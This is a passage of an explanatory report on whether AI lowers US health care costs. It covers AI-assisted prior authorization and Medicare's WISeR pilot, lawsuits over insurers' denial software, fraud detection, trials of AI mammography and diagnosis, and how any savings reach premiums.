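The most promising alternative is to settle the request before the patient leaves. If a doctor orders 18 sessions of physiotherapy and the insurer's guideline supports 12, software could tell her during the visit that the insurer will approve 12 immediately and what evidence it would need for the other six. If the record lacks a test result, the doctor could add it then instead of finding out from a denial letter.

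Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, tested such a system for prescriptions with the Cleveland Clinic and reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials caused by missing information. Optum sells the product, and its figures do not measure total spending. The insurer Highmark is developing a similar system with Abridge, the scribe company. More than 50 insurers have promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027.

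PHTI considers these projects too narrow to expand widely yet. Software can quickly approve a scan that plainly meets the criteria, but a clinician still has to judge an unusual use of a cancer drug. Each insurer also has its own criteria.

Instant approval could also reduce the savings. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told KFF Health News that authorization saves insurers money partly because it is slow and inconvenient. Some doctors avoid ordering a treatment because they expect a fight over it. If approval takes seconds, they will order it more often, and authorization will reduce spending only when the insurer's criteria exclude the treatment.

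### What appeals reveal about wrongful denials

Insurers initially deny about one authorization request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, doctors and patients appeal 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed, according to PHTI. At those rates, 1,000 denials lead to about 98 successful appeals and 22 unsuccessful ones, and nobody challenges the other 880 denials.

The 82% figure doesn't measure how often insurers wrongly deny care, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The clinic may also send a record that was missing from the first request, so the insurer may have been right to refuse the original version. Some of the other 880 denials may also have been wrong but gone unchallenged because the patient was too ill to appeal or the clinic decided that the staff time would cost more than the treatment would bring in.

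Reading the records behind a random sample of denials gives a better estimate. Federal investigators did this in a 2022 report and found that 13% of the authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's requirements, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. The denials dated from June 2019, before generative AI, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of today's software. But they show that human reviewers already refused a substantial amount of care that Medicare should have covered. A model trained to imitate those decisions would reproduce the mistakes.

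The harm to patients is harder to measure. In an American Medical Association survey cited by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, 24% of doctors reported that authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient, such as a hospital stay, permanent impairment or death. The survey counts doctors who remember at least one such case, so it cannot show how often the harm occurs. Doctors also have a professional interest in less paperwork.

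### Lawsuits over insurers' algorithms

Patients or their families have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, alleging that the insurers used software in place of doctors' judgement. The UnitedHealth case, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members allege that the insurer used the program's predictions to stop paying for nursing home care against the advice of the patients' doctors. They also allege that the program is wrong about 90% of the time, but they base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and people who appeal are not typical. UnitedHealth says the program guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

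In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families continue with their claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and that it failed to deal with them in good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court did not decide whether the program had made them instead.

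A suit filed in Kentucky in December 2023 makes similar allegations about Humana's use of nH Predict. Humana says people remain involved in its decisions. In 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to continue.

The Cigna suit, filed in California in July 2023, is about bills for care that patients had already received. Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis on an approved list. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs allege that the doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine tests. In March 2025, a judge let part of the case go ahead.

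These rulings decided only which claims could proceed. None of them found that an insurer's software had wrongly denied care.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but stricter criteria or different requests could also explain the increase. To separate these causes, researchers would need the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the patient's record for each case. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) calls for more transparency about how these tools approve or deny care.

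### How WISeR works

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. It covers 13 services, including spinal steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, surgery for spinal fractures and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS excluded emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. Medicare's coverage criteria for these services have not changed.

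A doctor can ask for approval in advance, either from the company that reviews requests in that state or through Medicare's usual claims contractor. If the doctor carries out the procedure without asking, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. GAO (2026), the agency that audits the government for Congress, describes both routes in a legal decision on the programme.

Medicare pays the companies a share of the money it saves when they turn down a request or a claim. For a request, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on the procedure in that region, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work.

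Suppose the average is $1,000, the company's share is $100, and each review costs it $15. The company then loses $15 on every approval and makes $85 on every denial that stands, so it has to deny at least 15 of every 100 requests to cover its costs.

CMS has several safeguards against wrongful denials:

- A licensed clinician must review every denial.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
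- The company bears the cost of every resubmission and can earn only one payment per patient for each service.
- It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds.
- CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

These measures give the companies a reason to avoid denials that doctors will challenge, but they are weaker when a doctor gives up. An appeal can begin only after Medicare has denied a claim, so the doctor must first perform the procedure without knowing whether she will be paid. If the patient never has the procedure, there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps its money. The penalty for poor work also looks small. Records that EFF obtained by suing CMS show that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, or $5 to $10 in the example above.

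### What happened in WISeR's first months

The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and colleagues compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, using electronic records from two years before the launch and six months after it. Spinal injections fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other services fell by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The prior-authorization requirement probably caused these declines, because there was no similar drop in services that CMS had planned to include but then postponed.

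The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services shrank from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted, or the companies may have fixed their early problems. Some patients may also have had their injections a few months late, which would make part of the first-quarter saving temporary.

Use can drop even when AI has not picked the right cases to refuse. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company reviewing requests in Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Any early reduction there would have come from paperwork, confusion or doctors' caution. The study did not establish whether patients needed the care they missed.

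The six companies' early records differ widely. The table draws on KFF Health News, the documents released to EFF, Hanson's *Newsweek* article about CMS's letters to the companies (*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*), and PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

| State | Company | Early record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS wrote in late February that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters | Hanson |
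| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | Hanson |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its online portal missed an extended deadline of 5 February | Hanson |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | The company reports an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the records support approval | KFF Health News |
| Texas | Cohere Health | 62% of requests approved at first submission, and 84% after a physician's review | PYMNTS |
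| Washington | Virtix Health | Denied more requests than it approved in the first three months | EFF |

Humata's 88% excludes requests whose records do not support approval, so it is not an approval rate for all requests. The gap between Texas and Washington is more troubling, because the companies in both states are supposed to apply Medicare's criteria. Washington's doctors may have sent weaker or less complete requests, but CMS told Virtix that the company's denial patterns raised questions.

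CMS promised decisions within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to the records EFF released. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. Payments were also late for some doctors. A radiologist in Oklahoma told KFF Health News that Medicare was taking six to eight weeks to pay claims it should have paid within 15 days.

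The companies blamed much of this on a rushed start. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Slow portals and missing letters can be fixed, so they are weak evidence against using AI review in the long run.

Errors in the decisions themselves would be more serious. One Arizona doctor asked to inject a patient's neck and received a denial about the middle of the back. The Oklahoma radiologist recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the procedure because of numbness. Doctors suspect that AI made these mistakes. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations, and CMS has published too little about the software for outsiders to tell whether AI caused the errors.

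### How much could WISeR save?

ASRA, a society of anaesthetists and pain specialists, reported in *CMS Announces “WISeR” Prior Authorization Payment Model for Fee-for-Service Medicare* (2025) that CMS hoped to save about $3 billion. There is no official figure for actual savings, but data on earlier spending give a sense of the scale.

Traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion nationwide on the chosen services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of that, over 20 times as much as in 2019, mainly because the average price per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200. The six states have about a fifth of the people in traditional Medicare. If they also had a fifth of the spending, a 20% fall in use would save nearly $500 million a year at 2024 prices, or almost $3 billion over six years.

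In January 2026, CMS began paying a flat rate of about $127 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut national spending on them by nearly 90%. At the new rate, the same 20% fall in use would save only about $120 million a year, or about $19 for each person in traditional Medicare in the six states. The price cut will probably save Medicare far more than reviewing individual requests, and it does not require anyone to decide which patients deserve treatment.

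Even the $120 million is a gross saving, before Medicare subtracts the companies' share and the cost of extra appeals, which CMS acknowledges it has planned for. Hospitals in Washington have hired staff to handle the paperwork. Delays can also move spending elsewhere. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one patient had already gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time a back procedure was approved.

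### The argument over WISeR's future

The government points out that fee-for-service payment rewards doctors for doing more procedures. Some of the chosen services have a poor record. A federal watchdog warned of possible fraud after Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and Medicare's independent advisers have flagged one of the spinal fracture operations as overused. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients, and CMS argues that early review protects them as well as taxpayers. Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency, said the purpose was "not to deny care".

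Critics object most to Medicare paying the companies in a way that rewards denials. A fixed fee per review would remove that reward, but it would also give the companies no financial reason to look hard for waste. Critics also question whether honest doctors should have to prove every case. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running WISeR, acknowledges that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud and abuse. CMS says doctors with high approval rates may earn an exemption, which would partly answer this objection.

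Critics also fear that WISeR will expand to more services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF released lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Sutton said in June 2026 that CMS was not considering changes to WISeR's list of services. Expansion would raise the potential savings, but delays and mistakes would do more harm in cancer care than in treatments for long-term back pain.

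Congress has not settled whether WISeR will continue. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funds, but the bill stalled. Congress then passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running and expires on 11 December 2026, so lawmakers could try again to cut off its funds in the next spending law, according to Hanson.

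### Finding fraud

Prior authorization is poorly suited to stopping outright fraud, because someone who bills for care that nobody received can also invent a medical record to justify it. Fraud detection software instead looks for suspicious patterns across many claims. It might flag a clinic that bills for 30 hours of appointments in a day, a supplier whose sales jump tenfold in a month, or a group of companies that all bill for the same patients. An investigator then checks the records, talks to patients and decides whether to stop payment.

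Fraud and abuse waste an estimated $59 billion to $84 billion a year in the United States, according to PHTI. Fewer than 1% of traditional Medicare claims are reviewed manually, according to earlier GAO work. Software that selected those claims well could therefore recover much more money without more reviewers.

Medicare has used predictive software since 2011, and in the early results, actual savings were far smaller than suspected savings. In the system's second year, CMS identified about $211 million in savings, but the health department's inspector general certified only $54 million as money the government had saved or could expect to save, a return of $1.34 for every dollar spent. The rest included payments that Medicare was unlikely to recover.

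Newer cases involve much larger sums. When the Justice Department announced charges against 324 people in June 2025, CMS said it had stopped more than $4 billion in false claims before paying them. Investigators used data analysis alongside tips and detective work, so nobody can say how much of that sum AI saved. Stopping a payment saves far more than discovering the fraud later, because fraudsters often spend the money or move it abroad.

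False alarms limit how aggressively an insurer can use fraud-detection software. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a program catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 8,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so only about one in seven flagged claims is fraudulent. At $60 a review, checking them all costs $3.45 million, which is worthwhile only if the average fraudulent claim caught is for more than about $430.

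If the insurer withholds payment until the review is finished, it pays the 49,500 honest claims late. A large hospital can manage the delay, but a small clinic may struggle to pay its staff. The insurer could avoid most of this harm by flagging fewer claims and concentrating on the most expensive ones, but it would miss some fraud.

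## Can AI make medical care itself cheaper?

AI can reduce the labour needed for some clinical work, and in simulations it diagnoses difficult cases more accurately than doctors while spending less on tests. There is much less evidence that it lowers what anyone pays for care. In the strongest trial, of breast cancer screening in Sweden, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% without missing more cancers. But reading is such a small part of the cost of screening that the hospital spends nearly all of the saving on the software.

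AI could reduce spending on care by reducing the labour a task requires, by helping doctors choose tests and treatments, or by preventing expensive illness. Saving labour lowers payers' spending only if clinics charge less, or if payers that run their own clinics spend less on staff. Better choices save money if the tests and treatments that patients avoid cost more than any new ones the AI recommends. Prevention saves money if the illnesses avoided would have cost more than monitoring and treating everyone in the programme, including the many who would have stayed well without it.

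### Reading mammograms with fewer radiologists

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

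The 44% cut in reading work comes from *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an account by Lund University, which led the trial. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it) and did not raise more false alarms. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group were called back for more tests but did not have cancer.

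Because a higher detection rate does not prove that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results: 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The results do rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's purpose.

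The value of the saved time depends on what a reading costs. A radiologist at Linköping University Hospital in Sweden costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 mammograms in that time, according to Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes about 69 hours. A 44% cut frees 30 of those hours, worth about €2,400, and the AI licence costs €1,900. The net saving is about €500, or 50 cents per woman. Taking each mammogram costs another €30.50, so the saving is a little over 1% of the cost of screening.

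The hospital saves that money only if it pays for 30 fewer hours of radiologists' time. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, expects radiologists to "focus on other clinical tasks", which might shorten waiting times, according to the managed-care journal AJMC. That would be good for patients, but the region that funds the hospital would spend as much as before. A hospital that buys readings from an outside company could save money immediately. Lyth and colleagues use a price of €4.80 per outsourced reading. At that price, 880 fewer readings would save about €4,200, or €2,300 after paying for the licence.

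The trial's results on workload and cancers do not show that any payer's price fell. Payers in the United States probably have less to gain from this method, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. With no second reading to remove, AI would have to speed up or replace the single reading.

### Does AI screening pay for itself?

To estimate whether AI saves money overall, economic models include the later cost of treating cancer. Lyth and colleagues modelled 1,000 women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Two radiologists read the 30% of mammograms with the highest AI risk scores, and one reads the rest. The hospital saves €20,703 on reading but pays €20,840 for the AI licence, so it spends €137 more before counting treatment costs.

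In the model, total costs still fall by €59,320, or 1.7%, because AI finds cancers earlier. Spending rises by about €70,000 for the two earliest stages and falls by about €130,000 for later stages. For this result, Lyth and colleagues assumed that AI does not add to the total number of cancers. Every extra cancer found at screening then means one fewer interval cancer, and interval cancers fall by about half.

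MASAI's final results, published after the model, make that assumption doubtful. Interval cancers were only 12% lower in the trial, and that difference may have been due to chance. If treatment savings shrank in proportion, they would be about €15 per woman over her lifetime instead of €60.

Hill and Roadevin (2026) reached a different conclusion about Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*. They used accuracy data from another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, and followed simulated women from their first screening invitation at age 50 until death.

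| Who reads the mammogram | Change in lifetime cost per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (standard) | | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | –£31 | 1,506 |
| Two people and AI | +£73 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | –£160 | 1,535 |

In this model, AI saves the NHS money when it replaces human readers. Adding AI while keeping both readers prevents the most deaths but raises costs, because the savings from earlier treatment do not cover the cost of the extra reading. Replacing a reader saves more in this model than in Sweden because Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost of each reading at £25.11, roughly ten times the Swedish figure. A hospital could check which estimate is closer to its own costs before buying the software.

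Using AI alone, the option that saves £160, has the least certain effect on patients. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial did not test AI alone. In the British model, the estimated effect of AI alone on women's health ranges from a small loss to a small gain.

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses a model to estimate that AI reading alone would raise total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars. It would miss 85 cancers, compared with 144 under standard double reading, but would raise 4,097 false alarms. Using AI to assist radiologists had better economic results.

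The Singapore study also shows that AI can be good value without saving money. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Reading by AI alone cost about 18,700 Singapore dollars per QALY gained, well below the £20,000 limit that Hill and Roadevin apply in Britain. A health system could reasonably decide to buy it, but taxes or premiums would have to cover the extra cost. Adding AI to two human readers in Britain costs £317,423 per QALY, which is poor value by the same standard.

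Some models also leave out part of the cost of using AI, which the 2025 review that Pearson cites found to be a common weakness. Hill and Roadevin include £3.89 per mammogram for computer systems, oversight and staff time, nearly twice the £2.02 licence fee, while Lyth and colleagues list only the licence. If a Swedish hospital had the same extra costs, about €4.50 per mammogram, the AI would cost more than the reading time it saved. But Sweden's extra costs may be lower than Britain's. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, thinks hospitals can start using AI fairly easily because they mainly have to connect the software to their existing systems.

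### Replacing a doctor's visit

AI saves more labour when it replaces a whole medical encounter than when it supports a radiologist who is still involved in every mammogram. The clearest case is in Utah, which began a pilot in October 2026 in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

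Doctors' oversight of the acne pilot loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. If a review takes five minutes and a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, reviewing every prescription adds $12.50 to each. Checking one in 20 would add an average of about 60 cents. Most of the possible saving therefore comes in the last stage, when patients depend most on the AI being right.

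An AI service that charges less than a doctor can still raise total spending if it attracts enough new patients. Suppose 60 people in a town see a doctor about acne each year, and their insurer pays $92 per visit, or $5,520 in all. If they all switch to an AI service that charges $30, the insurer pays $1,800. But the service is quick and needs no appointment, so people who would have bought a cream at the pharmacy may use it too. If 200 people use it, more people get treatment, but the insurer pays $6,000 plus the cost of the additional prescriptions.

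Using AI to renew a prescription may save less than using it to write a first one, because many doctors already renew prescriptions without a visit. In those cases, AI saves a few minutes of staff time rather than a $92 bill. AI renewals could still lower costs later if they keep patients from running out of blood pressure tablets. The acne pilot had been running for only two months by early December 2026, which is too short to show its effect on total spending.

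### Choosing tests and treatments

An accurate diagnosis can save money by sparing a patient unnecessary scans and the wrong treatment. Microsoft has tested this with the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One tracks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one argues for cheaper options and one checks the others' work. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

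The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The AI or a human doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient. A separate AI system holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The researchers priced each visit at $300 and took test prices from a large American health system's 2023 list.

In the final study, published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. Doctors diagnosed 36% with textbooks and the internet and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. The researchers also found that its investigations cost less than the doctors', according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can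 diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the study, gives costs for several variants of the system, all of which used o3, an OpenAI model that is now old. The doctors in that version of the study could not look anything up and worked on only the 56 newest cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
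|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 without the panel | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 82% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

The version with a spending limit cost $567 (19%) less per case than the doctors. The most accurate version and o3 on its own each cost more than twice as much as the doctors. Running the AI cost about 15 cents per case, so nearly all the difference came from the tests. A hospital could therefore buy the same underlying model and spend less or far more, depending on how it set up the system.

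One case shows how the cheaper version saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The MAI-DxO panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, then confirmed the answer with a targeted blood test, for a total cost of $795.

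The possible saving is larger if a wrong diagnosis leads to more spending, as it presumably would when the patient needs further tests. Dividing the average cost by the share of correct answers gives about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the doctors and $3,000 for MAI-DxO with a limit. But the doctors were generalists working alone. In practice, they would refer many of the patients they couldn't diagnose to a specialist, who might solve the case quickly.

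None of the difficult cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system looks for a disease that is not there. This matters for cost because most patients do not have a rare disease. Suppose five of every 1,000 patients have a difficult illness and the AI saves $567 on each, for a total of about $2,800. Giving 3% of the other patients an extra $100 test would cancel that saving.

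In an April 2026 *Science* study, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston also tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at choosing next steps, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*. In one case, it correctly flagged a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause of the symptoms. Doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's advice could not change what their care cost.

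Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at the same Boston hospital and compare its assessments with those of physicians. This will show whether it is as accurate with real patients as it was in simulations. To learn how AI advice affects spending, researchers would also have to randomly assign clinics to use it or not, then add up the cost of every test, referral and hospital stay over the following months.

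Hospitals paid by fee-for-service may not welcome the savings. AEI argues that providers are more likely to use AI to justify more care than to cut unneeded care. The same software could do either, since a hospital could remove the spending limit and advertise the higher accuracy.

### How cheaper detection can raise spending

When a test becomes cheaper or easier, doctors tend to order it for more people, and some of those people then need follow-up. Suppose AI cuts the price of a scan from $200 to $100, and doctors order it for 3,000 people instead of 1,000. If 5% of scans in both groups lead to a $1,500 follow-up, total spending rises from $275,000 to $525,000.

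| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of scans | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of follow-up | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| Total | $275,000 | $525,000 |

The extra scans would have to prevent $250,000 of later treatment to pay for themselves. If finding a serious illness early saves $20,000, they would need to find 13 more cases. But doctors usually scan the people at highest risk first, so the additional 2,000 people may include only four cases. Spending would then rise by $170,000, although the scans might still benefit those four people.

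Screening can also lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Doctors usually cannot tell which cancers are harmless, so they treat them all. The patient then has surgery or radiotherapy she did not need, and her insurer pays for it.

It is not yet clear how much overdiagnosis AI caused in MASAI, if any. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, and treating them early may have spared women worse illness, but others might never have caused harm.

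An expert panel takes the optimistic view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), noting that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The final results give this view some support, because AI improved the detection of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. However, a slow-growing invasive tumour that would never have caused symptoms could also be small and confined to the breast. Comparing the two groups at later screenings would help, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if AI had only found them sooner.

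Whether the extra cancers would have surfaced later or were harmless matters far more for spending than the time radiologists save. Lyth and colleagues put the first year of treatment for an early cancer at €12,652. With 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened, that is about €17,700, compared with a net saving of about €500 on reading. If the cancers would have surfaced later, most of that spending just happens earlier, and it may prevent much larger bills, since a cancer that has spread to other organs costs €22,752 every year. If the cancers were harmless, the whole amount is an added cost.

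### Preventing expensive illness

The most ambitious hope is that AI will keep people with chronic illnesses out of hospital. Pearl (2025), a physician who teaches at Stanford, makes this case in *AI could save lives and cut health care costs*. He points out that 60% of Americans have at least one chronic disease and that a short visit every few months is a poor way to manage it. He writes that AI connected to wearable devices could continuously monitor blood pressure, blood sugar and oxygen levels, and could detect fluid build-up in people with heart failure days before an emergency. He does not cite a trial in which such monitoring lowered total spending.

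Whether monitoring would save money depends mostly on who receives it. Suppose a programme for 100 people with heart failure costs $100 per person a month, including nurses to answer the alerts, and a hospital stay costs $15,000. The programme costs $120,000 a year, so it has to prevent eight stays to break even. If 20 of the 100 people would otherwise be hospitalised once that year, that is 40% of the stays. If AI can pick out 100 sicker people, 50 of whom would otherwise be hospitalised once, the programme only has to prevent 16% of the stays.

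AI could also make monitoring cheaper. If software handles the routine readings and the cost falls to $30 a month, the programme pays for itself by preventing three hospital stays. This is the best reason to think AI could succeed where older monitoring programmes cost too much. But false alarms would offset part of the gain. If 40 false alarms a year each led to a $1,000 emergency department visit, the programme would have to prevent about three more stays.

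Only a comparison with similar patients outside a programme can show whether it prevented anything. People often join just after a crisis, and many would have improved anyway. A good trial would assign patients at random and count the cost of all their care, since extra clinic visits and prescriptions can use up the money saved on hospital stays.

Experience with other digital tools is discouraging. Pearson writes that the Peterson Health Technology Institute has assessed more than 60 digital health technologies for chronic conditions and found that greater efficiency does not automatically lower costs. She blames this largely on how insurers and governments pay for care. Many of these products are not AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about newer AI systems. But an AI monitoring service would face the same problem if its maker charged a monthly fee per patient whether or not the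 service kept anyone out of hospital.

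## If AI lowers costs, do premiums fall?

Premiums fall only if the organisation that makes a saving passes it on, and often nothing forces it to. A hospital that uses AI to run more cheaply can charge insurers the same prices as before. An insurer can usually keep what it saves on its own paperwork, because the main federal limit on its profit caps the combined share of the premium that goes to administration and profit. Insurers do not list AI savings among the main reasons for their 2026 and 2027 premiums, and many of their actuaries expect AI in billing to raise costs.

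### From the hospital to the insurer

An insurer pays the price in its contract, whatever the service costs the hospital to provide. Suppose a hospital spends $9,000 on an operation, an insurer pays it $10,000, and AI then cuts the hospital's cost by $500. The hospital's margin rises from $1,000 to $1,500, and the insurer still pays $10,000. The insurer saves only if it negotiates a lower price when the contract is renewed. Medicare sets its own prices, so it would save only if the government lowered the fee.

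Insurers save sooner when AI reduces the amount of care patients receive. If AI helps prevent a $10,000 readmission, the insurer saves $10,000 without negotiating a lower price. The hospital loses that income, which gives it less reason to buy the tool.

Insurers struggle to bargain for lower prices where one hospital group dominates, and hospital groups have been growing by taking over doctors' practices. At least 47% of physicians worked for or were affiliated with hospital systems in 2024, compared with less than 30% in 2012, according to AJMC's *AI Billing, GLP-1s Among Forces Driving 9% Health Cost Spike* (2026). The same article links such consolidation to prices 17% higher for office visits and 3% to 5% higher for inpatient care. In Washington State, the insurer Premera Blue Cross told regulators that some providers had requested price increases of 10% or more and that regional monopolies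 had weakened the pressure to keep prices down. Pogue and Knapp quote the filing in their review for Georgetown University, *Early Signals Suggest a Second Year of Double-Digit Marketplace Premium Increases*.

This evidence shows that hospitals can raise prices, but it does not measure what they do with a saving. In theory, even a monopolist usually lowers its price a little when each extra customer costs less to serve, because the lower price brings in more customers. This effect is probably weak for hospitals, because insured patients pay only part of the price, so a discount attracts few of them. Much of the saving AI promises is also in overheads such as billing and scheduling, which barely change when one more patient arrives. A hospital facing higher wages and drug costs might still ask for a smaller price increase because of the saving. Premiums would then rise more slowly, but it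 would be hard to tell that AI was the reason.

Workers save nothing from lower hospital costs unless hospitals lower their prices, and even under generous assumptions the saving is modest. Hospital care accounts for about $11,520 of the average family premium. If AI cuts hospitals' costs by 5%, the low end of the forecast by Sahni and colleagues, and hospitals lower their prices by 2.5%, the insurer saves about $290 per family. If the insurer passes on the full amount, and the employer and worker split the premium as they do now, the worker pays about $76 less a year.

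### How the medical loss ratio works

The medical loss ratio limits how much of a premium the insurer can keep. eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, from the online edition of federal regulations, defines it as follows:

Medical loss ratio = (claims + spending on quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

The premium figure also accounts for transfers that compensate insurers with sicker members. The minimum ratio is 80%, or 85% for large-employer plans, though states can set a higher one. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference. In an example from the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, an insurer with $185,000 in adjusted premiums has a ratio of 75% when the minimum is 80%. It owes 5% of $185,000, or $9,250, and a customer who paid 1% of the premiums receives $92.50. The insurer must pay by 30 September of the following year.

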